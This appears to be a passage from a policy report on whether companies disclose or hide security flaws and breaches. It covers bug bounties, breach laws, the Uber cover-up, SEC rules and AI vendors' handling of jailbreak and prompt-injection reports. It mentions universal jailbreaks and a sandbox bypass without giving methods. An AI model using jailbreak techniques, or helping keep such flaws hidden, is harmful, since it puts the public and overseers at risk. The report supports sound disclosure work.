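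Of the fears identified in earlier research, Rivera Pérez and colleagues found that only the fear of negative press had become more prominent. An interviewee at a Dutch manufacturer feared that a day after the company published an advisory, a huge news article would say it had lots of problems. The security team would then have to explain itself to the company's leaders, even if it had fixed the flaw before publishing. An interviewee at a German manufacturer described the attitude of some colleagues as "we don't have vulnerabilities, we have robust products", and said they had wanted no public statements about vulnerabilities at all.

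Both manufacturers opened programmes anyway, partly out of concern for their reputations. Eight interviewees said a programme helps maintain customers' trust. Nine said it gives the organisation some control over disclosure, because researchers who know where to send a report are less likely to go public first. One added that "we also want to be involved in the narrative". A company that worries about its image may therefore invite reports to manage their publication.

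Three interviewees described defensiveness inside their organisations. One said developers react sceptically when a stranger tells them their software has a problem. Another said the legal department hesitated to publish how the company did certain things or to promise timelines. The study's title comes from the third, at the German manufacturer. Rivera Pérez and colleagues call this defensiveness recurring but limited, and say it occurs mainly early in a programme and then fades. The interviewee who described the developers worked at an organisation with no programme, so only two of the 15 interviewees whose organisations had one reported defensiveness.

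Software makers' fear of publication lasted longer when a flaw had no fix. Staff at a US manufacturer said they try hard to avoid disclosing such flaws because disclosure exposes customers as well as the company. Some researchers insist on publishing after exactly 90 days, which can force the company to disclose before it has a patch. This concern has little to do with ratings, since a maker with no interest in its score would share it.

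In the clearest admission of withholding, a product security lead at another Dutch manufacturer said that organisations publish "the least amount as possible" to manage legal risk while keeping up with legislation. New disclosure laws could require the security team to consult lawyers about what to publish. This would affect how much detail an advisory contains, and perhaps whether it appears at all, even without a rating.

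Most of the organisations publish advisories, and some also notify customers by email, phone or a customer portal. Flaws reported by outsiders seem more likely to lead to an advisory. The interviewee at the Dutch manufacturer who spoke of the ticking clock said that a report through the disclosure programme would "of course" result in one. At the US manufacturer, flaws that staff find go through the normal maintenance process, and customers receive the fixes in planned updates. Staff find 100 to 200 flaws a year, and outsiders report about 40. An update can come with an advisory, so the company may still disclose the flaws its staff find. But if companies routinely give these flaws less publicity, published records will understate how much companies search for flaws themselves, even when nobody intends to hide anything.

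None of the fears or difficulties the study lists involves a security rating. This is mild evidence against ratings having a large effect, at least at these organisations, though the interviewers didn't ask about ratings specifically. The sample also probably overrepresents open organisations, since a company that hides flaws to protect its image has little reason to discuss it with academics. The researchers used their own contacts and approached 48 companies without public programmes, but only three organisations without a public programme took part.

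### Why companies avoid or close bug bounties

A company can accept outside reports without paying for them. Eight of the twelve programmes in the Delft study offered no money, only thanks, a place in a hall of fame or a T-shirt. The lack of a bug bounty is therefore weak evidence that a company is hiding flaws from outsiders.

Economic models suggest that many companies would gain from paying hackers to report flaws. In the model by Gal-Or and colleagues, a software maker decides when to release a product and how much to pay for reports of severe and less severe flaws. Friendly hackers and attackers then race to find the severe ones. A larger bounty makes the friendly hackers work harder, so they are more likely to find these flaws first, and the maker then pays a known sum instead of suffering an attack. A bounty programme raises the maker's expected profit whenever conditions allow it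 to work.

A bounty also gives the maker some control over publication. Because the maker pays only for private reports, finders are less likely to publish before a patch is ready. A rating that counts disclosed flaws could therefore encourage a maker either to end its bounty programme or to pay more. If the maker publishes every flaw it pays for, each bounty adds to its count, which gives it a reason to close the programme. If it can require silence even after the repair, a bounty keeps flaws off the record that a finder might otherwise have published, so the rating gives it a reason to pay more.

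Companies may want a small bug bounty programme for reasons unrelated to their record. In Gal-Or and colleagues' model, the best number of hackers to invite to a private programme is always smaller than the expected number of attackers. *Crowdsourcing from Hackers*, which models bounties as a way to turn potential attackers into helpers, also finds that adding participants might make a programme less attractive to the company.

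Cost is the most common explanation for having no programme. Techzoom said bounties had not spread widely because organisations lacked incentives or regulatory guidance, or couldn't afford them. In the Delft study, one of the three organisations without a programme said it couldn't afford to hire someone to run one and held little data worth stealing. Another lacked the staff and feared promising a process it might not follow. The third was busy with mergers and restructuring. None gave fear of bad publicity as its reason, and the interviewees who raised that fear all worked at organisations that had opened programmes, but three organisations are too few to rule it out as a reason elsewhere.

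Interviewees reported that legal departments had a different worry, that a programme would encourage strangers to attack the company's systems. But a programme can also lower legal risk, which four interviewees saw as one of its benefits. For instance, it gives the company a formal way to handle reports that raise questions of liability.

Invalid reports are a growing burden. A Spanish financial company that pays bounties told the Delft researchers that it receives about 2,000 outside reports a year, of which 100 are valid. AI models make it easy to write a plausible report, but a person must still check whether the flaw exists. Gal-Or and colleagues note that automated reports can raise the cost of running a bounty even when they increase the number of real discoveries.

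The open-source project curl, whose software transfers data for a huge number of other programs, stopped paying bug bounties at the end of January 2026. Its lead developer, Daniel Stenberg, blamed a flood of worthless reports, many of them written with AI. The project still accepts reports and publishes the vulnerabilities it confirms, so fear of a bad record is a poor explanation for its decision.

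How a company handles valid reports can help distinguish these motives. A company that closes its bounty because of junk reports has no reason to stop publishing real flaws, while one that fears for its record has a reason to keep valid findings private but can tolerate junk, since junk never gets a CVE. The vendors in the large developer's paper fit the second description. They kept paying researchers to find flaws but stopped them from talking about the results, as the model in the previous section predicts for makers confident they can keep flaws secret.

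## Did breach-notification laws make companies more open or more secretive?

A company that loses its customers' personal data is usually required by law to report it, while a software maker can usually keep a flaw to itself legally. California's breach-notification law took effect in 2003, and by 2018 every other US state had passed one. Because the states acted at different times, researchers can compare companies that already had to report breaches with companies that didn't yet. Like AI risk ratings that penalize disclosed vulnerabilities, these laws put companies in a position where they suffer for reporting bad news about their own security.

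### What the laws require

A data breach happens when someone obtains personal information, such as bank details or Social Security numbers, without authorization. Under California's law, a company that discovers a breach must tell the people affected if an intruder has taken, or has probably taken, their unencrypted data. Some states require notice without unreasonable delay, while others set a deadline in days.

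Kesari (2024) points out that the laws also differ in less obvious ways. Some require companies to notify a state regulator or the credit agencies as well as the victims. The state, private plaintiffs or both may enforce them. The laws set different thresholds for how likely harm must be before a company has to give notice, and some companies decide for themselves whether a breach meets the threshold.

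The duty starts only when the company discovers the breach, so the number of reported breaches has the same structure as a count of published flaws:

Reported breaches = breaches × share detected × share of those reported

A company that monitors its network closely will detect more intrusions, send more notices and get more bad publicity than one that rarely looks. Unlike a count-based rating, breach-notification laws also penalize companies that stay silent. A company that has found a breach therefore has to weigh the harm from reporting it against the harm from being caught hiding it, multiplied by the chance of being caught.

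### Effects on victims

*Do data breach disclosure laws reduce identity theft?* (Romanosky, Telang and Acquisti, 2011) compared states with and without a breach-notification law, using identity-theft complaints that consumers made to the Federal Trade Commission between 2002 and 2009. It estimated that the laws reduced identity theft caused by breaches by 6.1% on average. An early version of the study, whose data ended in 2007, found a reduction of only 2%, according to Schneier's *State Data Breach Notification Laws*.

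Complaints are useful evidence because they come from victims, so a company can't lower the figure by keeping quiet. But a notice may prompt people to check their accounts and report a theft they would otherwise have missed, which would hide some of the laws' benefit.

Later research is less encouraging. In *Do US State Breach Notification Laws Decrease Firm Data Breaches?*, Vaaler and Greenwood (2023) studied the whole period in which states adopted the laws. They found no fall in the number or size of breaches or, over the longer term, in the misuse of stolen data. Their estimates are precise enough to make a large undetected effect unlikely. However, a notification law should raise the share of breaches that companies report, which could hide a real fall in the number that happen. Other researchers who used a similar method did find significantly fewer breaches after the laws. Some of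 the disagreement may come from treating all the laws as one policy, since Kesari finds that their effect on identity theft depends on their design.

Supporters of the laws expected companies to improve their security to protect their reputation and sales. *Sound and Fury, Signifying Nothing?* (2024) tested the effect on sales and found no fall in revenue across 302 stores after a retailer disclosed a breach. Other retailers' customers might be less forgiving. But if shoppers mostly ignore breach notices, publicity gives companies little reason either to improve their security or to hide breaches.

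### Attacks that companies kept quiet

*Do firms underreport information on cyber-attacks?* (Amir, Levi and Livne, 2018) examined disclosure to investors, using 276 attacks on 156 companies listed on US stock markets between 2010 and 2015. In 143 cases, the company disclosed the attack before or when outsiders discovered it. In 47 cases, an outsider discovered an attack that the company had known about for at least two days and not disclosed. Companies dismissed the other 86 as immaterial, meaning too small to matter to investors.

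A company's shares fell by an average of 0.72% in the month after it disclosed an attack itself, too little to distinguish from ordinary market movements. They fell by 3.56% when an outsider exposed the attack.

If reporting an attack costs a company 0.72% of its value and exposure costs 3.56%, as these averages suggest, hiding the attack is cheaper when the chance of exposure is below roughly 20% (0.72 ÷ 3.56). The withheld attacks were probably worse than the disclosed ones, so reporting them would have cost more than 0.72%, and hiding them would have been cheaper even at a somewhat higher chance of exposure.

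Amir and colleagues conclude that companies withhold information about their more severe attacks. On a ten-point severity index, withheld attacks averaged 4.92 and disclosed ones 4.32. Companies' own damage estimates were about three times as large for withheld attacks, but only 32 companies across the two groups gave one. Neither difference is statistically strong. Investors punishing companies for secrecy probably also explains some of the larger fall in share prices after withheld attacks, although the researchers report that their results hold after adjusting for this.

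I find a different problem harder to dismiss.

Outsiders are most likely to discover large attacks, because stolen cards and passwords turn up elsewhere. The 47 exposed cases could therefore be the worst of a much larger group of mostly minor attacks.

The study also produced a figure of 40%, which is easy to mistake for the share of attacks that companies hide. It actually estimates how suspicious investors must be before managers choose to disclose. In Dye's model, silence costs a company the average loss that managers withhold, multiplied by the probability, in investors' eyes, that they are withholding one. Managers disclose any loss smaller than that. If disclosed losses are spread evenly between zero and this cut-off, the cut-off is twice the average disclosed loss, or 1.44%. Therefore:

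Probability of withholding × 3.56% = 1.44%, which gives a probability of about 40%

Investors seldom have reason to be that suspicious of a company that has announced nothing, so silence is normally cheap.

Companies under closer observation were more open. An average of 14 stock analysts followed the companies that disclosed attacks, compared with 10 for those that withheld them. Clear rules also seem to matter. In a later study of insider trading, Amir, Levi and Livne (2019) found that where state law clearly required managers to report an attack, they were less likely to trade on the news before disclosing it. Where the duty depended more on managers' judgement, they tended to trade on attacks they were withholding.

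### Burying the news

A company can obey a notification law and still limit the attention its breach gets. In *Data Breach Announcements and Stock Market Reactions*, Foerderer and Schuetz examined US breach announcements from 2008 to 2018 and used the *Wall Street Journal* to measure how busy the news was each day. They found that companies timed their announcements to coincide with other big stories. According to *Firms time announcements of data breaches to bury the bad news* (2022), this reduced the median loss in market value from $347 million to $85 million.

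Companies also release good news on the day they disclose a breach. *Strategic News Bundling and Privacy Breach Disclosures*, which covers breaches from 2005 to 2014, found that share prices fell by 0.27% on average when a breach was disclosed. Each positive news report beyond the company's usual number could raise the return by 0.47%, more than offsetting the fall. The study found that disclosure laws made returns worse even when companies used this tactic, so the laws seem to have raised the cost of reporting a breach as well as the cost of hiding one.

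Obaydin, Xu and Zurbruegg (2024), in *The unintended cost of data breach notification laws*, found evidence of a less direct form of secrecy. After states adopted the laws, companies' shares became more likely to crash. The researchers suggest that managers who might have to announce a breach hold back other bad news so the market won't overreact, and the price drops sharply when the accumulated news comes out. The effect was stronger where managers had more reason to hoard news or could do so more easily. But crashes are only an indirect sign of hoarding, and the withheld news may have had nothing to do with security.

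Ashraf and Sunder (2023), in *Can Shareholders Benefit from Consumer Protection Disclosure Mandates?*, found a more favourable result. After the laws passed, the return investors demanded for holding a company's shares fell on average. Ashraf and Sunder argue that managers had taken real steps to reduce the risk of attack. The two findings are compatible because a company could improve its security while becoming more guarded about its other troubles.

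### Uber's bug bounty payment

Uber, the ride-hailing company, is an example of how a company can use a programme meant for disclosure to conceal a breach. In 2014 a hacker downloaded personal information about roughly 50,000 people from Uber's storage on Amazon's servers, using a login key visible in public code on GitHub. Uber disclosed the breach to the FTC, which then began investigating the company's security. Joe Sullivan joined as chief security officer in April 2015, and a month later the FTC demanded details of any other unauthorised access to users' data.

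The U.S. Department of Justice's *Former Chief Security Officer Of Uber Convicted Of Federal Charges* describes the evidence from the trial. On 4 November 2016, Sullivan testified under oath to the FTC about Uber's precautions. Ten days later, hackers emailed him to say they had stolen Uber's data and demanded a ransom. They had found the same kind of key in Uber's private GitHub account and had taken records on about 57 million users, including 600,000 driver's licence numbers.

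Sullivan told a subordinate that they "can't let this get out". Uber then paid the hackers $100,000 in bitcoin through its bug bounty programme, although it didn't yet know their names. In return, the hackers signed non-disclosure agreements that described the theft as research into vulnerabilities and falsely stated that they had taken no data. In January 2017 Uber identified them and had them sign again under their real names.

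Nobody told the FTC, and Sullivan approved new statements to the agency that Uber encrypted its stored data, even though the hackers had found some of it unencrypted. When Dara Khosrowshahi took over as chief executive in the autumn of 2017 and asked about the incident, Sullivan gave a false account. The new managers discovered the truth and disclosed the breach that November. The hackers had meanwhile broken into another company, Lynda.com, and tried to ransom its data too.

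In October 2022 a jury convicted Sullivan of obstructing the FTC's investigation and of misprision, the crime of concealing someone else's felony. The court sentenced him to three years' probation and a $50,000 fine, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Former Chief Security Officer Of Uber Sentenced To Three Years’ Probation*. In a settlement with prosecutors, Uber accepted responsibility for hiding the attack, according to ASIS International, an association of security professionals. The FTC withdrew its acceptance of an earlier settlement with Uber and drew up a stricter one.

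On appeal, Sullivan argued that the agreement had authorised the hackers' access after the fact, so there was no felony to conceal. Courthouse News reported that one judge asked when such a payment would "stop being bug bounty and start being unauthorized hush money". The Ninth Circuit upheld the conviction in March 2025, holding that permission has to exist at the moment of access, so a later agreement could not make the hack legal (Ninth Circuit, *Appendix to the Petition for a Writ of Certiorari*, 2025). The U.S. Supreme Court declined to hear the case on 29 June 2026 (U.S. Supreme Court, *Order List*, 2026).

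The jury convicted Sullivan only for hiding the breach. But Uber had also learned that reporting a breach could hurt it, because its disclosure of the 2014 breach had led to the FTC investigation. Sullivan's team knew that news of a second breach would "play very badly" after what Uber had told the agency. The threat of prosecution didn't outweigh that worry, perhaps because they expected the breach to stay secret.

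### The SEC's rule and its penalties

Companies listed on US stock markets must also disclose material security incidents to investors. Under Item 1.05, a rule adopted in July 2023 by the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates those markets, a company has four business days to disclose an incident after deciding that it is material. The disclosure must cover the incident's nature, scope and timing and its likely effect on the company, but can omit technical details about vulnerabilities if disclosing them would interfere with the response. Because the deadline depends on when the company makes its decision, the rule also forbids it to delay that decision unreasonably.

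The SEC's best-known penalties for misleading disclosures came under older rules. In 2020, it emerged that hackers had planted malicious code in an update from the software maker SolarWinds and used it to enter some customers' systems. In October 2024, the SEC announced settlements with four of those customers for playing down the breaches. Unisys paid $4 million, Avaya $1 million, Check Point $995,000 and Mimecast $990,000. Unisys had described attacks as a hypothetical risk when it knew that intruders had already got in. Avaya had told investors about stolen emails but not about files the intruders had also accessed.

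All four companies paid penalties for what they had said or left out, not for the attack itself. Avaya and Mimecast had each disclosed the attack but were penalized because their accounts were incomplete. A cautious lawyer might conclude that a company should report more fully, or that it should say as little as the law allows.

The SEC sued SolarWinds itself and its security chief, Timothy Brown, in October 2023. A judge dismissed most of the claims in July 2024, including those about how the company had described the attack after learning of it. The main surviving claim concerned a statement on the company's website that praised its security practices, though employees' internal messages contradicted it. The SEC dropped the rest of the case in November 2025.

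That surviving claim could affect how hard companies look for flaws, because it relied on employees' candid notes about weaknesses as evidence against their employer. A company can avoid this risk by fixing the weaknesses or by not boasting about its security. It could also discourage its engineers from writing such notes, but it would then know less about its own flaws.

Banking associations petitioned the SEC in 2025 to withdraw Item 1.05. According to LexBlog, they argued that public disclosure conflicts with confidential reports meant to warn other potential victims, and that the procedure for delaying an announcement interferes with police investigations. HKU Business School's *Timely Cybersecurity Disclosure and Information Manipulation* describes a related criticism, that fast deadlines may force a company to reveal a weakness before it can repair it, which gives it a motive to manipulate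 information about the incident to gain time. But RANE, a risk-analysis company, warned that looser rules or enforcement could lead some companies to spend less on security. The rule appears to still be in force, since *SEC cybersecurity disclosure rules 2026 update* still lists the four-day deadline as a requirement.

### Why nobody can count hidden breaches

Nobody knows what share of breaches companies hid before or after the laws, so we can't directly measure whether the laws made them more secretive. Outsiders exposed all 47 withheld attacks in Amir and colleagues' study, so that count leaves out any attacks that stayed hidden. If outsiders expose half of all hidden attacks, the total is 94. If they expose one in ten, it is 470. We can't tell from the share-price data which total is closer.

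Comparing totals doesn't help much either. Listed companies disclosed about 300 attacks between 2010 and 2015, while the telecommunications company Verizon counted more than 20,000 breaches in the US private sector. But most American businesses aren't listed, and many attacks are too small for a listed company to have to report. Most victims in Verizon's database are anonymous, so researchers can't check which ones stayed silent.

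A company may also fail to report a breach because it never noticed it, and outsiders can't tell this apart from secrecy. Uber's breach stayed hidden for a year and came out because the company changed its chief executive. Uber wasn't listed on a stock market at the time, so a study of share prices would have missed the breach even if Uber had disclosed it.

The laws have almost certainly put more breaches on the public record, because companies now send notices that they previously had no duty to send. The studies of timing, bundling and crash risk suggest that managers also became more careful about how and when they released bad news, which can happen even at a company that reports more breaches.

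### From breaches to AI flaws

A breach is harder to hide than a flaw that an AI company finds in its own testing, because a breach has victims. Customers notice strange charges, card companies trace them, and thieves sometimes advertise what they have stolen. A flaw found in testing may have harmed nobody, and the company often has no legal duty to report it. If the company quietly fixes the flaw on its own servers, outsiders are unlikely to find out, so even a mild penalty for publishing could make silence more attractive. The penalty may well be milder than for a breach, because a repaired flaw that hurt nobody is less embarrassing than 57 million stolen records.

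Count-based ratings also lack the extra penalty that breach laws impose for concealment. Coalition's formula gives a CVE the same weight whether the maker published it promptly or a researcher exposed it a year later, unless attackers have become more likely to use it in the meantime. A maker that hides a flaw therefore risks a rating penalty little larger than the one it would have received for publishing at once, though buyers and courts may still punish the concealment.

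Publishing a vulnerability on a busy news day can distract investors, but it wouldn't improve the maker's score under Coalition's formula, which adds up the CVEs for a whole period. An AI company could still avoid a penalty by classing a vulnerability as expected behaviour or ruling it out of scope, much as Uber described a theft as research. The insider-trading study suggests that managers behave better when the duty to report is clear, but CVE rules leave the first decision on many doubtful AI flaws to the maker.

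The breach studies tell us much less about how hard companies look for problems. A notification law could discourage monitoring, but these studies measured breaches, identity theft and share prices, not search effort. Monitoring for thieves also differs from testing an AI model for jailbreaks, which is more of a choice. A company can't choose whether thieves attack it, and it has good reason to watch for them whatever the law says about notices.

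The Uber ruling gives outside researchers some protection. The appeal court noted that if companies could change the terms of access after the fact, they could also withdraw permission from a researcher who had acted in good faith, and that the risk of prosecution might then keep people out of bug bounty programmes. The court did not decide whether joining such a programme gives a researcher legal permission.

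## How do AI companies treat flaws that outsiders find?

Outside researchers who want permission to test an AI product usually have to look for it in the maker's disclosure policy, which states which flaws the company accepts reports about, whether it pays for them and when the finder may publish. Piao and colleagues collected these policies for 264 AI vendors. They took the vendors from product lists in nine AI categories by the market-research firm Gartner, and left out companies that only put a chatbot on their website. For each vendor, they searched the bug bounty platforms, the standard file in which websites list a security contact, and the company's own pages. Their data run to August 2025.

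Researchers found no reporting channel at 96 of the AI vendors they examined, or 36%. About 40% paid for reports, 16% accepted them without paying, and the other 21 vendors gave only a contact address. Among developers of AI models, only 8% lacked any channel.

Just 48 vendors, or 18%, mentioned flaws specific to AI. The researchers divided the relevant text of these policies into 422 excerpts. Two of them separately classified a random 100 and agreed closely, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.82 (1 would be perfect agreement). The policies differed greatly by type of flaw:

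| Type of flaw | Policies accepting it | Policies excluding it |
|---|---|---|
| Unauthorised access to data | 9 | 0 |
| Model extraction (copying the model itself) | 9 | 1 |
| Prompt injection | 10 | 4 |
| Harmful or insecure output | 10 | 12 |
| Jailbreaks | 3 | 8 |
| Hallucination (made-up answers) | 1 | 6 |

These numbers are small, and a company's policy doesn't always reflect what it does. Cursor, which makes a coding assistant, had fixed a prompt injection flaw even though its policy didn't mention AI. Still, the companies were most willing to accept reports of flaws that could expose their own technology or their customers' data. Discrimination, toxic content and misinformation made up 41% of the publicly reported incidents involving these vendors, but only 5% of the vendors accepted reports about such problems. That fits the economic prediction that a maker will neglect flaws that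 mostly harm other people, although the companies give different reasons.

### Why companies exclude jailbreaks

The largest developers have revised their programmes since August 2025, but their general bounties still exclude jailbreaks. In October 2025 Google opened an AI bounty that pays up to $20,000 for flaws such as an attack that changes a victim's account. According to SecurityWeek's *Google Offers Up to $20,000 in New AI Bug Bounty Program*, Google said a reward programme wasn't "the right format for addressing content-related issues". In March 2026 OpenAI opened a public bounty for safety problems, such as hostile text that takes over a user's AI agent at least half the time, but left jailbreaks to occasional private campaigns. The security bounty policy that Anthropic published in May 2026 also excludes jailbreaks.

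Google has given the fullest explanation. In a policy quoted by Piao and colleagues, it says that a jailbreak affects only the user's own session and may be "completely infeasible" to prevent fully. Google has also said that fixing such problems "requires long-term, cross-disciplinary efforts". OpenAI's policy similarly describes them as complex and unsuited to ordinary security fixes, according to *The potential value of AI safety bug bounty programs*, an undated post on the Effective Altruism Forum. Among the other vendors that Piao and colleagues studied, the most common reasons were that the flaw had no demonstrable impact (eight vendors) or was expected behaviour (seven).

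The argument that a jailbreak affects only the user's own session works for a chatbot tricked into swearing, but not for a user who wants help with a weapon, because the victims would be other people. The argument that fixes require long-term work is stronger, since a company that paid for every jailbreak could keep paying indefinitely without fixing the underlying weakness. But it is a better reason for limiting payments than for refusing reports. Barton-Cooper and Gleave (2026), in *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It*, also dispute that every fix takes so long, because some methods let a developer block a whole class of jailbreaks after seeing a few examples.

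### Where a finder can take one

Barton-Cooper is a research manager at MATS, a research organisation, and Gleave runs FAR.AI, which publishes the leaderboard of jailbreak costs and tests models for several developers. They write as people who have tried to report jailbreaks themselves. The main routes in mid-2026 were:

| Route | Who can use it | Terms |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's jailbreak bounty | Accepted applicants | Paid, with a non-disclosure agreement (NDA) |
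| Anthropic's programme for cyber jailbreaks in Claude Fable 5 | Anyone | Unpaid, no NDA, publication once both sides agree on timing |
| Anthropic's email address for jailbreaks | Anyone | No reward mentioned |
| OpenAI's biology bounty | Accepted applicants | Up to $50,000, with an NDA |
| Google's in-product feedback | Users | No promise of action |
| SpaceXAI's safety email address | Anyone | No reward from its bounty programme |

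Barton-Cooper and Gleave say a researcher who doesn't take part in the bounties has "nowhere to safely disclose" a jailbreak related to chemical, biological or nuclear weapons. This slightly overstates the problem, since Anthropic's policy invites anyone to email it about jailbreaks. But an email address is only useful if the company acts on the messages. In October 2025 Barton-Cooper emailed SpaceXAI, then called xAI, about a universal jailbreak that had produced instructions for a chemical weapon, and received only an automated reply.

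The two also tried Google's feedback tools. A user can give an answer a thumbs-down and label it unsafe, but gets no acknowledgement and has no way to explain the method behind the jailbreak. Google has a separate form for legal complaints, where it warns that it may take no action. Google might learn from either tool that its model gave a bad answer, but an engineer would need to know the method to block the jailbreak.

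Anthropic's jailbreak bounty isn't open to everyone. Anthropic (2025) said it kept an earlier round invite-only so that it could give timely feedback. That is plausible, given the junk reports that other bounty programmes receive. The need for timely feedback explains why Anthropic limits the number of participants, but not why they have to sign an NDA.

### Silence after the fix

OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 Bio Bounty Program* (2026) places all "prompts, completions, findings, and communications" under NDA. Anthropic's terms, as quoted by Barton-Cooper and Gleave, forbid participants from disclosing jailbreaks, "even resolved ones", without the company's express consent. Barton-Cooper and Gleave read both agreements as having no end date. In coordinated disclosure for ordinary software, by contrast, the finder typically waits a few months and then publishes.

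There is a good case for keeping a flaw secret until it is fixed. Anyone who saw a working jailbreak on social media could copy it, and for some subjects a single success might be enough to do serious harm. Barton-Cooper and Gleave accept this. Secrecy can also make some sense after the fix, because the same technique may still work on a competitor's model.

But in that situation the competitor needs to know about the technique, and it isn't clear that the NDAs allow the finder to share it. Under its policy for ordinary security flaws, by contrast, Anthropic asks researchers not to publish until they have its written confirmation, but promises never to stop them reporting similar flaws to other organisations. The Fable 5 programme, which Anthropic opened after the US government had cut off access to the model, also lets finders warn other developers. Anthropic evidently doesn't think every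 dangerous flaw has to stay secret permanently.

Barton-Cooper and Gleave conclude that the NDAs protect the companies' reputations more than the public. They infer this from how broad the terms are; neither company has said so. They propose a narrower agreement that would keep prompts and harmful outputs secret but let finders describe their work in general terms once the flaw is fixed or a set period has passed. Finders could also alert governments and other affected developers. A general description would give attackers little help but would let raters and buyers learn that the jailbreak had existed.

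The economic model predicts that a maker that can keep its flaws secret will offer a bounty with a permanent NDA. In July 2026 OpenAI made its temporary biology bounty permanent and doubled the top reward from $25,000 to $50,000, but still required an NDA. It was therefore spending more on the search for flaws without making it easier to publish the results.

### Who decides how serious a jailbreak is

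AI companies grade the jailbreak reports they receive, often against criteria that the finders can't see. In Gleave's experience at FAR.AI, companies listen but argue about severity, and set their own timetable for improving their safeguards. Companies like to advertise that their models withstood outside attacks, so they have a reason to grade a successful attack as minor. Barton-Cooper and Gleave want companies to publish their criteria and let an independent expert hear appeals. Under their proposal, a company whose leaders overruled the expert would have to count the case in published statistics.

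A shared scale would make it harder for a company to play down a jailbreak, and Anthropic has published a draft scale for jailbreaks that could help with cyberattacks. It has five levels, from informational to critical. Graders score how much the jailbreak adds to an attacker's abilities, how many kinds of task it works for, how easily someone can turn it into an attack, and how easily an attacker could find it. The sum of the four scores sets a minimum level, which graders may raise but not lower.

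The fourth severity score depends on disclosure. A technique that is already public gets the maximum, while one that a trusted reporter keeps confidential gets zero. This makes sense for deciding how urgently to respond, because criminals can use a public technique immediately, but it would be a bad basis for rating companies. If two developers had the same jailbreak, the one that let the finder publish could be given a worse severity score than the one that insisted on confidentiality. Anthropic proposes the scale as a common language for developers and governments, not as a product rating, but a rater could easily borrow it to measure severity.

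### A dispute over a missing CVE

Ordinary software flaws have better reporting channels than jailbreaks, but people who report them can still end up disputing what the company tells its users. In May 2026 the researcher Aonan Guan accused Anthropic of silently fixing a flaw in Claude Code, without issuing a CVE or mentioning the flaw in its release notes. Guan had reported the flaw through Anthropic's bounty programme on 3 April, and Anthropic had closed the report as a duplicate. SecurityWeek's *Anthropic Silently Patches Claude Code Sandbox Bypass* gives both accounts.

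Anthropic replied that its own security team had found the flaw first. It said it had put the fix in a public code repository on 27 March and shipped it in a new version of Claude Code on 31 March, three days before Guan's report. (Guan dates the repair to a slightly later version, released in April.)

If Anthropic's dates are right, it had good grounds for treating the report as a duplicate. But users still had no notice that they had been exposed, which was Guan's other complaint. Companies that had turned off automatic updates had no particular reason to install the fix quickly, while attackers could study it in the public repository. Guan made a similar complaint about an earlier flaw, which did get a CVE. That CVE named a software component that Guan thinks most Claude Code users have never heard of, so they wouldn't have recognised it as a warning.

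Anthropic does publish other flaws in the same product. In an advisory for a different Claude Code flaw, which GitLab reproduces, Anthropic lists a CVE, tells users to update and thanks the outsider who reported it. The difference may be due only to who found each flaw first. Like OpenAI and the US manufacturer in the Delft interviews, Anthropic may treat its own staff's findings as routine, without considering its reputation.

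The missing CVE helped Anthropic's record under a count such as Coalition's, whatever the reason it was missing. The CVE that named the component instead of Claude Code probably didn't help, because Coalition adds up flaws by vendor. A company trying to protect its score would have gained nothing from that choice.

### What researchers have proposed

Researchers usually break a developer's usage policy when they test its AI models for harmful answers. In 2024 Shayne Longpre of MIT and co-authors argued that people who do this in good faith deserve legal protection, called a safe harbour. Many companies already promise one for ordinary security work. Piao and colleagues found a safe-harbour clause in 67% of the policies that mentioned AI and 18% of those that didn't.

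A company's promise not to take legal action against researchers may not cover jailbreaks. Anthropic, for instance, makes this promise for good-faith research that follows its security policy, and reserves the right to judge which research qualifies. Since the same policy puts jailbreaks out of scope, a researcher can't be sure that the promise covers work on them. Anthropic could remove the doubt by adding a sentence that says whether it does.

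*In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough* (2025), which Longpre wrote with 33 others, named three obstacles: a lack of legal protection, weak reporting channels and no custom of reporting flaws. In *General-Purpose AI Needs Coordinated Flaw Reporting*, Longpre and Appel (2025) called on developers to invest in fixing all three. Longpre's group wanted standard report forms and a centre to coordinate disclosure between companies. Longpre told Myers, who reported on the group's paper for Stanford's AI institute, that it "can't just be a framework on paper". HackerOne, which runs bug bounties for many companies and would gain business if more developers opened them, backed the proposals (Cohen and Sherrets, *HackerOne Joins Call for Action on AI Third-Party Evaluation and Flaw Disclosure*).

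Before building a reporting tool, Longpre, Zhu and colleagues compared 12 existing reporting systems and consulted 49 experts from 32 organisations, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google (*FLARE-AI*, 2026). Many of the AI researchers they spoke to didn't know that the developers' reporting channels existed. The forms had between 7 and 53 fields, and only three systems allowed anonymous reports. They also found little evidence that developers publish the reports they receive or share them with competitors, even when the same flaw could affect a competitor's model.

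The FLARE-AI reporting tool begins with three yes-or-no questions about whether the flaw has already caused harm, whether someone could use it maliciously and whether it involves child sexual abuse material. If it involves such material, the tool doesn't accept the material and directs the reporter to the proper authorities. Everyone else fills in at least six fields, and the tool turns the answers into a standard report they can download and send to several developers, security agencies and incident databases at once. The tool doesn't keep a copy, so the reporter decides who sees the report.

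Outsiders can report flaws to CERT, the vulnerability coordination centre. Its staff can review a report, contact every affected vendor and issue a CVE, according to Carnegie Mellon University's *CMU Researchers Help Close a Critical Security Gap Across AI Platforms*. That would make it harder for a developer to keep a flaw quiet, at least if the flaw qualifies for a CVE.

*AI Needs a Better Way to Report Flaws, So We Built One* (Zhu, Ghosh and Longpre, 2026) describes the July release of its flaw-reporting tool as a demo that delivers reports to only a few organisations. Nobody has yet measured whether the tool leads to more reports or faster fixes. If it leads to more reports, companies will look worse under any rating that counts incidents, even if their products haven't changed.

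An August 2026 proposal drafted by Nvidia, Cisco and others would create a confidential exchange where companies could report AI security incidents and near misses (SiliconANGLE, 2026). The organisers would warn affected parties and look for recurring failures. Companies could then report problems without harming a public score, but buyers would know no more than before about which products were safe.

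### Are ratings the cause?

No company cites a rating in these policies and statements as its reason for excluding jailbreaks, requiring silence or leaving out a CVE. The researchers who criticise the companies don't blame ratings either. Barton-Cooper and Gleave blame concern for reputation and fear that a record of a known risk could help someone sue, while Longpre and colleagues suggest that competition discourages developers from sharing what they learn. By itself, this is weak evidence that ratings play no part, because a company that hid flaws to protect its score would be unlikely to admit it.

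The travel company Tripadvisor excluded its AI product from its bug bounty in December 2018, and four other vendors excluded particular AI problems in 2023. An early 2025 copy of Google's *Abuse Vulnerability Reward Program Rules* already listed jailbreaks as out of scope. Coalition's ranking can't have caused any of these decisions because it launched in April 2025, but it could still discourage companies from reversing them.

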